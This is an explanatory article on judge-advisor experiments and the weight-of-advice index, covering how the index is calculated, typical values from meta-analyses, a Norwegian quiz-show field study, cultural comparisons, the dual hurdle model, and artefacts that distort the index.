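# The weight of advice: how people revise their judgements when a recommendation disagrees with them

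## What is a judge-advisor experiment, and what does the weight of advice measure?

Advice taking is the branch of judgement research that studies how people revise an opinion after receiving a recommendation. For example, a manager believes that a new product will sell, and then an expert returns a lukewarm report on it. The manager can ignore the report, adopt the expert's view or settle somewhere in between. Psychologists have studied this situation in the laboratory since the 1990s, mostly with judge-advisor experiments. They usually summarise the result in one number, the weight of advice, which is roughly the fraction of the way that a person moves from their first answer toward the recommended one.

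### The framework and the usual procedure

Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the judge-advisor framework in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Research on decisions had paid little attention to advice until then, and they wanted studies that would "represent the social aspect of many important decision making situations" (quoted in Chang, 2014, *Is It Best to Have It All*). The judge makes the decision and is responsible for it, while the advisor offers a recommendation and has no further say. Unlike the members of a jury, the judge and advisor don't have to reach a common answer, and the judge is free to ignore the advice.

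*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) counts as advice any information from another person, several people or an algorithm, whether or not the advisor argues for it.

The procedure usually has three steps: the judge answers a question, sees the advisor's answer, and then answers the same question again. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), for example, thirty undergraduates answered 15 questions on a computer about the dates of historical events from the past 300 years. For each question they typed a best estimate, along with a low and a high estimate that they thought had a 95% chance of enclosing the true date. They learned that there would be a second round only after the last question. The computer then showed each question again, with the student's first estimate and the estimate of an advisor identified only by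 a letter. The student typed a final estimate and was free to use the advice or ignore it.

For each question, the computer drew the advice at random from 50 answers that other students had given in an earlier study, so the advice had the same spread and the same mistakes that a student would meet when asking classmates. The letter changed with each question to show that the estimate came from someone new. Yaniv never showed the students the correct dates, so they couldn't track whether their own estimates or their advisors' were more accurate.

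Yaniv also paid a bonus of one Israeli shekel, about 30 US cents at the time, for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. The bonus gives the judge a reason to make the best use of the advice rather than repeat the first estimate without thinking. Not every experimenter pays for accuracy. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, paid participants a flat €5 in an experiment on the airline distances between European capitals.

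That experiment also had participants revise each distance estimate before going on to the next, and rate their confidence both times. Some received all their advice from one earlier participant, and others from a newly drawn one on every trial. A control group answered everything twice without advice, which let the experimenters separate the effects of advice from those of practice. Other researchers choose questions that everyone knows equally little about. *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making* describes a task in which adults of different ages saw 12 pictures of jars, each holding between 36 and 273 coins, and received advice with no source given.

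Some experimenters skip the initial estimate, as Chang notes. They can still see whether the answers end up near the advice, but without a starting point they cannot measure how far any one judge moved.

### The formula, with an example

Yaniv prints one question as a sample, about the year in which the Suez Canal opened. The judge's initial estimate is 1905, the estimate of "advisor K" is 1830, and the line for the final estimate is blank. Suppose that the judge fills in 1885. Then:

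weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

= (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = −20 / −75 ≈ 0.27

The denominator is the gap between the judge's first estimate and the advice, 75 years. The numerator is how far the judge moved towards the advice, 20 years. Both differences are negative because the advisor's date is earlier, but the signs cancel. The units cancel too, so a researcher can compare weights from questions about years, kilometres or coins.

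A weight of 0 means that the judge kept the initial estimate. A weight of 1 means that the judge adopted the advice whole, and a weight of 0.5 that the judge stopped exactly halfway. To see why it counts as a "weight", write w for it and rearrange the formula:

final estimate = (1 − w) × initial estimate + w × advice

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, define the index by treating the final estimate as a weighted average of the judge's initial estimate and the advice. This describes where the judge ended up, whether or not they got there by averaging.

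Researchers calculate a weight for each answer. In Yaniv's study, 30 students each answered 15 questions, which gave 450 weights. Researchers then usually average the weights, which can hide very different habits in how people respond to advice.

The weight of advice measures how much influence the advice had. The formula doesn't include the true answer, so researchers need a separate measure of error to tell whether the advice helped. The canal in the example opened in 1869, so the advice reduced the judge's error from 36 years to 16. If advisor K had said 1980 and the judge had moved to 1925, the judge would still have moved 20 years across a 75-year gap, and the weight would still be 0.27, but the error would have grown to 56 years.

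The weight of advice does not measure trust directly, although *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes it as an index of "trust behaviour". A judge may move only a little because the advisor seems unreliable or because the judge is sure of their own estimate, and the weight of advice is the same in both cases. Some experimenters therefore ask about trust and confidence separately.

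### Variants of the formula

The formula above keeps the plus and minus signs. Some researchers take absolute values instead, so that only the sizes of the two differences count:

|final − initial| / |advice − initial|

Others turn the question round and report the weight on the judge's own estimate, which is the share of the gap that the judge left uncrossed:

|advice − final| / |advice − initial|

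Which of these a researcher picks makes no difference as long as the final estimate lies between the other two. The judge has moved toward the advice, so the signed ratio is already positive and taking absolute values doesn't change it. The distance the judge has moved and the distance that remains add up to the whole gap (20 + 55 = 75 in the example), so the weight on the judge's own estimate is 1 minus the weight of advice. The calculation for the Suez Canal question is as follows.

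| Final estimate | Years moved toward the advice | Weight of advice (signed or absolute) | Weight on own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1885 | 20 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1867.5 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1830 | 75 | 1 | 0 |

In Yaniv's first study, more than 95% of the final estimates fell between the initial estimate and the advice. The variants of the formula give different values for final estimates outside that range, and all are undefined when the advice equals the judge's initial estimate. Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments, included studies that used variants of the formula. That seems reasonable as long as final estimates outside the range are about as rare as they were in Yaniv's data.

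### Egocentric discounting

If judge and advisor are equally good at dating historical events and make their mistakes independently, both opinions deserve equal weight, so 0.5 is the natural point of reference. Egocentric discounting means that the judge gives the advice less weight than this when nothing suggests that it is less accurate than their own estimate. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) based their account of advice taking on egocentric discounting and the reputation that an advisor acquires. Chang calls egocentric discounting the most robust finding in advice research. Judges typically move only about a third of the way towards the advice.

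A low weight on advice is egocentric discounting only if the judge has no good reason to think the advisor less accurate. A historian who hardly changes a date after hearing a schoolchild's answer has such a reason. To show egocentric discounting, an experimenter has to remove reasons like this, which Yaniv did by recruiting judges and advisors from the same population of students. The advisors' dates were wrong by 49.6 years on average and the judges' initial dates by 56.1, so the advisors were, if anything, slightly more accurate. An average weight well below 0.5 is then hard to justify by the quality of the advice. A single low weight is much weaker evidence, because the judge who wrote 1885, for example, may have remembered something about the canal.

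Not all authors apply this condition. Bailey and colleagues use the term "egocentric discounting" whenever people weigh their own estimates more strongly than those of others. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* uses it to mean giving an advisor less influence than a Bayesian model (a statistical model of how a person should combine evidence) assigns. If the advisor is clearly the better of the two, a judge who moves exactly halfway toward the advisor's estimate has weighted both opinions equally, and so has not discounted in Bailey and colleagues' sense, but may still have moved less than the model requires.

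### Why numbers, and why strangers

Researchers like numerical questions because a number lets them measure partial persuasion. Yaniv says the main methodological advantage of numerical advice is that researchers can easily measure both how the judge weighted it and how much accuracy the judge gained. Verbal advice is harder to measure this way, since there is no obvious point 27% of the way toward agreeing with a friend who says "don't take that job". Choices between options need a measure of their own. Questions of fact also have correct answers, which the experimenter needs to score errors and pay a bonus. The task has some parallels outside the laboratory, since doctors, weather forecasters and lawyers all give numerical estimates to people who have decisions to make.

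With an anonymous advisor, the judge has no one to please or offend. Yaniv's students also typed their answers in private and did not have to justify them, so if they stuck to their first answers, the wish to save face was probably not the reason. Anonymity also makes it easy for the experimenter to make up the advice. In Yaniv's third study, the computer raised or lowered the judge's own initial estimate by a set number of years, between 15 and 75, and showed the result as advice. This gives the experimenter exact control over the size of the disagreement, but the advice adds no independent information about the correct answer.

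The design leaves out most of what people ordinarily mean by advice. The judge sees that advisor K said 1830, but not why. Chang reports that Dalal and Bonaccio distinguished five kinds of advice in 2010: recommending an option, recommending against one, giving neutral information about the options, suggesting how to go about the decision, and offering moral support. A bare estimate is closest to recommending an option, but the decision makers Dalal and Bonaccio studied responded most positively to neutral information.

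The judge and K do not talk to each other either, so the judge cannot ask how sure K is of the estimate or where it came from, and K cannot object when the judge ignores it. In many experiments K never meant to advise anyone. Yaniv's lettered advisors, for example, were students who had only answered questions for an earlier study. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that most judge-advisor studies do not, strictly speaking, deal with advice, if advice means an opinion offered to help someone else decide.

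The most important thing these experiments leave out may be a relationship between judge and advisor. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 articles from psychology and management research and classed 121 of them as behavioural, mainly laboratory experiments. Participants in such experiments typically receive advice they did not ask for, from someone they will never meet, and decide within minutes. The other 22 articles were field studies of organisations, where managers usually seek advice from people they know and may take months to decide, with their time, status and reputation at stake. Kämmer and colleagues conclude that unsolicited advice from anonymous strangers plays only a minor role in organisations, and probably elsewhere. But field researchers often rely on what professionals later recall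 about the advice they sought, and have found it hard to measure how much the advice influenced them.

An ongoing relationship between judge and advisor also changes what a given weight means. A judge in the laboratory has little to gain except accuracy, so a low weight looks like a missed chance to be more accurate. A manager who will work with the same advisor next year may follow the advice more closely to keep the advisor's goodwill, or less closely to avoid looking incompetent. Kämmer and colleagues point out that equal weighting may be the wrong standard when the decision maker cares about more than accuracy.

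## How far do people usually move toward advice?

Published averages for the weight of advice are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed the early experiments in *Advice taking and decision-making*. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, report that Bonaccio and Dalal concluded the weight was 0.2 to 0.3.

Bonaccio and Dalal did not pool results across studies, but wrote that meta-analyses would be appropriate once enough studies had accumulated. Bailey and colleagues later conducted one and found a pooled weight of advice of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). They searched four databases in February 2020 and asked researchers for unpublished results, which gave them 346 effects from 53 articles, covering 129 separate samples and 17,296 participants. Each effect is the average weight of advice in one condition of an experiment,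 so a study in which judges heard from both a novice and an expert could contribute two.

Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, did a separate meta-analysis of 102 samples and found nearly the same average, 0.37. In the 37 samples where the experimenters had not manipulated the advice, the average was only 0.305. This difference probably explains some of the gap between the 2006 figure and the later ones. Experimenters often manipulate advice by introducing an expert, and judges move further toward experts.

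### The advisor's description and the type of question

Bailey and colleagues sorted the effects by what the experimenter had told the judge about the advisor. They classed novices as low quality, fellow participants as neutral, and both experts and the average of several earlier participants' estimates as high quality.

| What the judge heard about the advisor | Samples | Pooled weight of advice | Estimate after adding possibly missing studies |
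|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests low quality | 24 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Neutral | 90 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Suggests high quality | 45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Some samples appear in more than one row. When Bailey and colleagues tested the predictors together, only the description of the advisor still made a difference to the overall average.

Judges seem to give different weights to advice from novices and from neutral advisors (unknown peers), but the difference is small. Bailey and colleagues write in their discussion that the two weights did not differ. They attribute this to risk aversion, arguing that judges treat average advisors much like poor ones because they worry more about getting bad advice than they hope for good advice. But in their own joint analysis, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037).

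They also conclude that the advisor's perceived accuracy matters but the actual accuracy of the advice does not. The evidence for this is thin. Actual accuracy predicted the weight of advice when they tested it alone, but they left it out of the joint analysis because they could code it for only 35% of the effects.

When judges knew nothing in particular about the advisor's quality, how far they moved depended on the type of question. They moved 35% of the way toward the advice on objective questions, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on questions that Bailey and colleagues classed as subjective or uncertain, such as stock forecasts. People might take more advice on subjective questions because they feel less sure of their own opinions, or because other people's opinions help to settle what counts as a good answer. The data don't show which reason is correct, but they count against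 the argument that people would take less advice on these questions because there is no right answer for the advice to bring them closer to. The category combines stock forecasts, which will turn out right or wrong, with ratings of a service, which may never do so.

### Signs of missing studies

A meta-analysis overstates an average if studies with low values tend to go unpublished. Without this problem, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the pooled value. Here they didn't, and a standard test for asymmetry was significant (p = 0.012). Bailey and colleagues also used the trim-and-fill method, which adds hypothetical studies until the scatter is symmetrical. It added eight, all with weights of advice below the average.

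They take this as a sign that discounting may be even stronger than the literature suggests. The last column of the table gives the adjusted estimates for each kind of advisor, and the largest drop is for high-quality advisors, from 0.48 to 0.41. But the test for lopsidedness was not significant within any of the three groups. It is also unclear why low weights would be hard to publish, since researchers in this field expect discounting. Small studies may have used different tasks or advisors from large ones, which would produce the same lopsided pattern.

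### Why 0.39 is a poor prediction for any one setting

The confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.42 shows how precisely Bailey and colleagues estimated the average over all conditions. Predicting the result of the next experiment also requires knowing how much the conditions differ from each other.

They differ a great deal. Bailey and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.015 between studies and another 0.012 between conditions of the same study. Chance differences in who took part made up only 0.16% of the total variance. The two components add up to 0.027, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.16. If the true weights roughly follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean:

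0.39 ± 1.96 × 0.164 ≈ 0.07 to 0.71

So a researcher who knows nothing else about a new experiment should expect an average weight anywhere from almost no movement to nearly three-quarters of the way toward the advice. By the same calculation, judges would move more than halfway, on average, in about one condition in four. Knowing that the advisor is neutral narrows the range only slightly. For those conditions alone, the average is 0.38 and the range is 0.08 to 0.68.

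The averages for single samples show the same spread. The lowest in the meta-analysis was 0.11, from 35 students in Germany who estimated calories. The highest was 0.75, also from Germany, where children under five decided how much to feed some animals. Averages vary even for similar questions in one country, ranging from 0.33 to 0.69 across samples of Americans who guessed weights. Helmer and colleagues also report high variation between studies and between participants, based on more than 100,000 individual responses from 49 studies.

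The pooled figure also depends on which experiments researchers happen to have run. If more of them had used experts as advisors, or asked for forecasts instead of historical dates, the figure would be higher, even with no change in how people respond to advice. Experiments that resemble hospitals or boardrooms would be a better basis for predictions about those settings, but there are few of them. In 111 of the 129 samples, judge and advisor had contact only through a computer.

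### A test outside the laboratory

A Norwegian television programme, *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"), closely follows the judge-advisor procedure, but for much more money. In each episode, one contestant plays against the viewers, who send in answers through an app. The questions are deliberately odd, such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, or how long a skateboarder takes to get down a bobsleigh track in summer. The contestant wins a round by coming closer to the right answer than the average viewer estimate. Winnings build up from round to round, to a maximum of 100,000 kroner (about $10,000), but whether the contestant keeps them depends on the final round.

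After giving an initial estimate, the contestant can consult two or three friends or relatives, two or three celebrities in the studio, or the app players in the contestant's home town, whose average answer then appears. Each source is available once per episode. Everyone has the same 30 seconds to answer, so the advisors can't base their estimates on the contestant's. The contestant then decides whether to change the answer.

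Løhre and Halkjelsvik analysed five seasons, from 2018 to 2022. The 49 contestants made 382 judgements and took advice on 147 of them. In three cases the advice was identical to the initial estimate, which leaves 144 usable weights. The mean weight was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.64, so on average the contestants gave the advice more weight than their own estimates. Løhre and Halkjelsvik note a similar result for family doctors who received an algorithm's estimates of patients' cancer risk, whose mean weight was 0.54.

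Better advice does not explain why the contestants moved further. Their own estimates missed the right answer by 21% of the response scale on average, and the three kinds of advisor missed by 20% to 22%. The advice hardly improved their answers. Contestant and advisor were wrong in the same direction in 117 of the 147 cases, so a compromise could not cancel much of the error. Løhre and Halkjelsvik calculated that the average error would have been 21% or 22% of the scale whether the contestants had ignored all the advice, adopted all of it or always moved halfway toward it.

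There are several possible reasons for the high weight, and Løhre and Halkjelsvik could test some of them in part.

**Stakes.** The pot in the final round averaged 46,490 kroner, roughly a month's salary in Norway. Contestants saved their requests for advice for the rounds with more money at stake. In the last four seasons, none of them asked for advice in the first round, while 33 of 39 did in each of the last two rounds. But the size of the pot in the final round had no visible relation to how far they moved toward the advice (the correlation was 0.001). With only 39 contestants in that comparison, a moderate relation in either direction remains possible. Even the smaller pots were large by laboratory standards, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the same people would have done for a few coins.

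**Requested advice.** People may follow advice more readily if they have asked for it, and in most laboratory experiments they haven't. In the first five rounds, contestants could ask when they felt they needed help. By the last round, most of those who still had a source left had to use it or forfeit it. If free choice raised the weight of advice, the weight should have been higher in the earlier rounds, but it was 0.54 in those rounds and 0.59 in the last. However, the stakes also rose over the rounds, which could have hidden an effect of free choice.

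The difficulty of the questions might alone explain the mean weight of 0.58 on the show, but there were no easy rounds for comparison, so this is only a guess. Nearly all the questions were hard, and some concerned events that had not happened yet. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite two experiments by Gino and Moore from 2007, in which judges gave advice a weight of about 0.4 on easy questions and slightly over 0.5 on difficult ones. The show's mean is also close to the 0.55 that Bailey and colleagues found for subjective or uncertain questions with a neutral advisor.

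**Publicity.** An average of 663,000 people watched the fifth season. A contestant who rejects a relative's answer in front of that audience may seem ungrateful, and one who adopts it can share the blame if it turns out to be wrong. The advisors also usually explained how they had arrived at their estimates, which anonymous laboratory advisors rarely do. These conditions were the same in every round, so the data can't show how much they mattered.

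Most of the advice came from more than one person. If contestants weighted everyone's opinion equally, including their own, two friends would together get 0.67, three would get 0.75, and the average of a whole town would get almost 1. By that standard, a weight of 0.58 is still egocentric discounting. However, the home-town averages were no more accurate than the contestants, so the number of people behind them was a poor guide to their value. In the last four seasons, contestants gave the home town a weight of 0.61, celebrities 0.63, and friends and family 0.53, but the differences were not statistically significant.

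Because these conditions came together in every episode, Løhre and Halkjelsvik could not separate their effects. Separating them would take an experiment in which some people answer the same questions in private, or for very little money, while everything else stays as it is on the show. Past experiments are not much help, because although Bailey and colleagues found no effect of optional advice or of the number of advisors, fewer than 5% of their studies examined optional advice and fewer than 6% examined the number of advisors. The producers also chose contestants who would enjoy being on television, and who may take advice differently from most people. Still, the show is a good reason not to assume that people outside the laboratory discount advice as much as students do inside it.

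### Age, gender and country

Bailey and colleagues found no effect of age, gender or individualism (how far a country's culture puts the individual's needs ahead of the group's). They tested all three by comparing whole samples, checking, for instance, whether samples with more women had higher average weights. This kind of comparison can easily miss a modest effect when the samples also differ in their questions, advisors and payments. Researchers who give the same task to different people do find some differences.

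Some of the experiments in the data that Bailey and colleagues collected did find differences by age. In one on rental prices, students with an average age of 19.5 gave advice a mean weight of 0.43, and adults with an average age of 72 gave it 0.58. In another, German children estimated numbers of animals, and the weight was 0.47 among ten-year-olds and 0.27 among seventeen-year-olds, although the groups had only 16 and 12 children. Bailey and colleagues accept that they had too few children and older people to draw conclusions about them, so their null result on age applies to adults between about 18 and 65.

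Kausel and colleagues compared men and women in 48 samples and found that men took less advice, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They attribute part of this difference to men's greater overconfidence.

A fair comparison between countries needs questions that are equally difficult in both. In 2012 Mercier and colleagues found that Japanese students followed advice more than French students did, but some of the questions were about Western history, such as the year Marilyn Monroe died. The Japanese students' initial estimates were much less accurate, so these students may have followed the advice more because they knew less.

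Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, tried to remove this problem. Their participants played a meteorologist estimating the yearly rainfall in 12 unnamed regions. For each region, they saw three or six equally precise measurements and wrote down an initial estimate. They then saw a simulated colleague's estimate, which was the mean of three or six other measurements from the same region. All participants saw the same numbers, and local knowledge couldn't help them. On average, participants and the colleague had equally good information, so the ideal weight on the colleague's estimate over the whole task was 0.5.

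The 149 German students gave the advice a mean weight of 0.37, and the 142 Chinese students gave it 0.44. Both groups gave the advice less weight than their own estimates, and neither confidence interval reached 0.5. The Chinese students more often went to the midpoint, while the Germans more often kept their own estimate. Schultze and Chen also checked whether the Chinese students were better at working out averages, but found no sign of this, as both groups' initial estimates were about equally close to the mean of the measurements.

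This result is compatible with the null result for individualism. The two countries differ by 0.07, while the standard deviation between studies in the meta-analysis is about 0.12. Schultze and Chen point out that published averages from China alone range from 0.24 to 0.65. With so few samples from collectivistic countries, a difference this small would be hard to detect.

Individualism may not have caused the gap. By the usual measures, Germans are also less comfortable with ambiguity than Chinese people, and might ignore a conflicting opinion for that reason. The Chinese students were also about five years younger on average. And when Schultze and Chen first tried out the task on 83 other German students, using a computer, the mean weight was 0.44 in the trials where judge and advisor had the same number of measurements, which matches the Chinese figure. That version is not strictly comparable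 with the later one, because judge and advisor sometimes had no measurements at all. Still, the two groups of German students differed by nearly as much as the Germans and the Chinese did.

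## What does an average weight of advice hide, and when does the index mislead?

The average weight in a study can be 0.4 because every judge moves 40% of the way toward the advice, or because 60% of the judges ignore the advice and 40% adopt it completely. In the second case, no individual judge has a weight of 0.4.

These patterns can lead to very different errors. The Suez Canal opened in 1869. Suppose that 100 judges all date the opening to 1905, and an advisor tells them 1830. If each judge moves 40% of the way toward the advice, they all answer 1875, which is 6 years off. If 60 keep 1905 and 40 switch to 1830, they miss by 37 years on average (0.6 × 36 + 0.4 × 39). Compromise does so well here because the true date lies between the two estimates. If the canal had opened in 1800, the average error would be 75 years either way.

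The standard deviation can reveal the split, since it is 0 when everyone moves 40% of the way to the advice and about 0.49 when 40% of people adopt the advice and the rest ignore it. But researchers often average each judge's weights first. A judge who adopts the advice on six questions and ignores it on nine has a mean weight of 0.4, so a sample of such judges looks the same as a sample of judges who move 40% on every question.

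### Choosing, averaging and weighting

Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that the weights peaked at 0, 0.5 and 1, a pattern that an average hides. Across four experiments, judges kept one of the two estimates unchanged in close to half of all cases, moved to the midpoint in about a fifth, and settled on some other point in between in the remaining 30% or so. The exact shares are less certain than the pattern, because *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports peaks of only about 10% each at 0 and 1. Soll and Larrick also found that most participants would have been more accurate if they had averaged every time.

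People seem to know that they could average estimates even when they don't. In an experiment in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants averaged when they combined other people's estimates but often ignored the advice when they revised their own, even though they got identical feedback on the accuracy of past judgements.

Some tasks produce much steadier behaviour. *In human–machine trust* reports an experiment in which 89 participants repeatedly judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display. They saw a computer's recommendation on most trials and the correct answer after every trial. The experimenters plotted how far each participant's judgement moved against how far away the recommendation was. A straight line, which corresponds to one constant weight, was the best of three models for 36 participants at both the start and the end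 of the experiment, and for 77 in at least one of those phases.

The experimenters suggest that participants settled into one habit because the questions were all alike and the feedback showed them that their strategy worked. That is plausible, but the experimenters compared the straight line only with two curves, on which people give distant advice either more or less weight. They did not test a model of a person who adopts the advice on some trials and ignores it on others. A straight line could still have fit such a person best of the three, with a slope equal to the share of trials on which they adopted the advice. The experimenters saw little sign of mixed strategies in the plots, but the formal comparison does not rule them out.

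### A model with two stages

If judges often keep their own estimate or fully adopt the advice, a model should treat those responses separately from compromises. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) presents the dual hurdle model, which Himmelstein developed to do this. A hurdle model treats a cluster of identical values, such as zeros, separately from the rest. This one has two hurdles because weights cluster at both 0, where judges keep their own estimate, and 1, where they adopt the advice.

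In stage 1, the judge declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. The model gives the first two responses these probabilities:

P(decline) = e^(β₁x) / (1 + e^(β₁x) + e^(β₂x))

P(adopt) = e^(β₂x) / (1 + e^(β₁x) + e^(β₂x))

The remaining probability is the chance of compromising. The x stands for the predictors, such as the advice distance or the advisor's competence, and the β's for the strength of their effects. β₁x is the score for declining, β₂x is the score for adopting, and the score for compromising is fixed at 0. Because e⁰ = 1, that fixed score appears as the 1 in the denominator. If declining has a score of −0.12 and adopting a score of −1.10, for example, the exponentials for declining, adopting and compromising are 0.89, 0.33 and 1. Dividing each by their total of 2.22 gives a 40% chance of declining, 15% of adopting and 45% of compromising.

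Stage 2 applies only to judges who compromise. Their weights follow a beta distribution, a family of curves that covers only the values between 0 and 1:

weight ~ Beta(φμ, φ(1 − μ)), where μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₃x)) and φ = e^(β₄x)

The curve has mean μ and precision φ, which measures how closely the weights cluster around the mean. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 2, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With the same mean and φ = 10, the standard deviation is about 0.15, so most compromises fall between 0.2 and 0.8.

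The average over all judges combines both stages:

mean weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × μ

A researcher who sees only this average can't tell which stage has changed. The next table shows two ways the mean can fall from 0.375 to 0.30.

| Invented example | Decline | Adopt | Compromise | Mean weight in a compromise (μ) | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 15% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.375 |
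| More judges decline | 52% | 12% | 36% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Compromises stay closer to home | 40% | 15% | 45% | 0.33 | 0.30 |

In the first two rows, the judges who compromise give the advice exactly as much weight as their own estimate, but the overall mean is well below 0.5. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore raise the possibility that egocentric discounting arises largely because people often give advice no weight at all, rather than because they generally underweight it.

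They applied the model to data from three earlier studies, in all of which many weights were exactly 0 or 1. In one of these, a 2015 experiment by Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, judges estimated the distances between European capitals. The low weight on advice close to the judge's own estimate came mainly from stage 1, because judges declined such advice more often. But egocentric discounting came mainly from stage 2. Even judges who compromised tended to stay nearer their own estimates, so outright refusals cannot fully explain the discounting.

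In data that Logg, Minson and Moore published in 2019, people used algorithms more than human advisors only in stage 1. In the third study, Himmelstein and Budescu's own study of forecasting, many effects of advice distance differed between the stages. In all three studies, some people tended to choose between their own judgement and the advice, while others tended to average the two.

Himmelstein and Budescu describe stage 1 as a low-effort decision and stage 2 as a high-effort judgement, but the weights alone don't show how much effort either stage took. A judge may think hard about a recommendation and then reject it, or move to the midpoint out of habit. In the model, an exact midpoint is also just another compromise, although Soll and Larrick found a peak there as well.

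Helmer and colleagues have since fitted the model to the responses from their 49 studies. Overall, participants compromised most often and adopted advice in full relatively rarely, but in some studies they declined advice more often than they compromised.

Compromise can be the most common response even if people favour choosing, as Soll and Larrick concluded, because they counted both declining and adopting advice as choosing. In the invented example, 45% of judges compromise, which is more than the 40% who decline or the 15% who adopt, but those two groups together make up a 55% majority.

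### When the advice is equal or close to the first answer

The weight of advice is a ratio, and some of its faults come from the division. The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and a different formula would not solve this problem. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a paper on advice taking by patients with schizophrenia, points out that nobody can tell in these cases whether the judge stuck to the first answer or followed the advisor.

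Experimenters usually drop these answers, which are rare. They made up 2.33% in *Belief Revision and Delusions* and 0.67% in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, they made up 2.6% of age judgements and 1.0% of trustworthiness judgements.

Losing one or two answers in a hundred hardly changes an average, but the missing answers are not a random sample. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* used correct answers as advice on some questions, so a judge's own estimate could match that advice only if the judge was right. The study removed 16 trials because the estimate matched the advice, and in all of them the judge had already known or guessed the answer.

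Near-agreement distorts the average more than exact agreement does, because the formula still gives a number. Suppose a judge raises an estimate from 100 to 105. If the advice was 150, the weight is 5 / 50 = 0.1. If the advice was 102, the weight is 5 / 2 = 2.5, even though the judge made the same five-point change. The average of the two weights is 1.3, as if the judge typically went past the advice.

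Small slips can produce weights above 1. In the colour experiment, participants answered with a mouse on a sliding scale, and the experimenters think that many missed the point they were aiming for. A slight miss changes the weight more when the advice is close to the judge's first estimate. Weights above 1 made up 14.3% of responses in the phases when the recommendations were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, and 6.9% in the phase when they could be up to 10 points off. Typing a number avoids slips of the mouse, but people also round. A judge who starts at 100, hears 103 and types 105 gets a weight of 1.67.

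### Answers outside the range

Weights below 0 or above 1 can be deliberate. A judge may move away from an advisor who seems unreliable, or go past the advice after deciding that both estimates were too low. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* argues, by contrast, that nobody can sensibly give advice more than 100% of the weight. The experimenters used absolute values and set everything above 1 to 1.

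Other studies handle such answers differently. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* truncated the 2.67% of weights that fell outside the range, a common practice in this field. *Vigilant conservatism* dropped such weights. In the study of faces, the researchers removed only weights above 1.3 or below −1.3, then moved any remaining weights more than three standard deviations from the mean closer to it.

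The choice of rule can change the result. The following table applies these rules to five invented weights: −0.5, 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2.

| Rule | −0.5 becomes | 1.2 becomes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every signed weight | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| Truncate at 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Take absolute values, then cap at 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Drop everything outside 0 to 1 | missing | missing | 0.27 |
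| Drop only weights beyond ±1.3 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.30 |

Absolute values are the worst of these choices when judges sometimes move away from the advice, because they count a move away from it as a move towards it. Truncation changes the same judge's weight to 0. Bailey and colleagues name this as a limitation of the studies in their meta-analysis, because a 0 should mean that the judge ignored the advice and because truncation keeps the average from falling below 0. They conclude that it biases results toward finding that people take advice. The lower cut-off does have that effect, but the upper one lowers the average, so the net bias depends on whether more weights fall below 0 or above 1.

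In Soll and Larrick's experiments, only 4.6% of the answers gave a weight outside the range from 0 to 1. In the colour experiment, 26% did, and truncation moved all of these weights to 0 or 1. This gave the histogram clear peaks at both ends, much like Soll and Larrick's, that were absent from the raw weights.

*In human–machine trust* raises the question of whether Soll and Larrick's peaks were also an artefact. Truncation cannot explain most of their size. Even on the lower figures, the two peaks held about 20% of the responses, and truncation could have produced at most 4.6 percentage points of that.

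The artefact still matters for anyone who uses the dual hurdle model, which doesn't allow weights outside 0 to 1. If a researcher truncates noisy slider data and then fits the model, it will treat a slip of the mouse that pushes a weight below 0 or above 1 as a decision to decline or adopt the advice.

### Revision without advice

People also change their answers without any advice, because someone has asked them to think again. The formula counts all of this movement as the advisor's influence.

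Suppose a judge ignores advice that is 50 units higher than the initial estimate, and the revised estimate is 10 units higher half the time and 10 units lower the other half. The signed weights are 0.2 and −0.2, which correctly average to 0. Setting negative weights to 0 raises the average to 0.1, and taking absolute values raises it to 0.2, so with either method a researcher would report advice taking that did not happen.

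Signed weights can mislead too, because the initial estimate appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A judge might believe that the Suez Canal opened in about 1885 but carelessly type 1905. If the judge ignores the advisor's estimate of 1830 and answers 1885 when asked again, the weight is 0.27, the same as for a judge who was partly persuaded by the advice. The initial error increased both the distance to the advice and the judge's apparent movement towards it.

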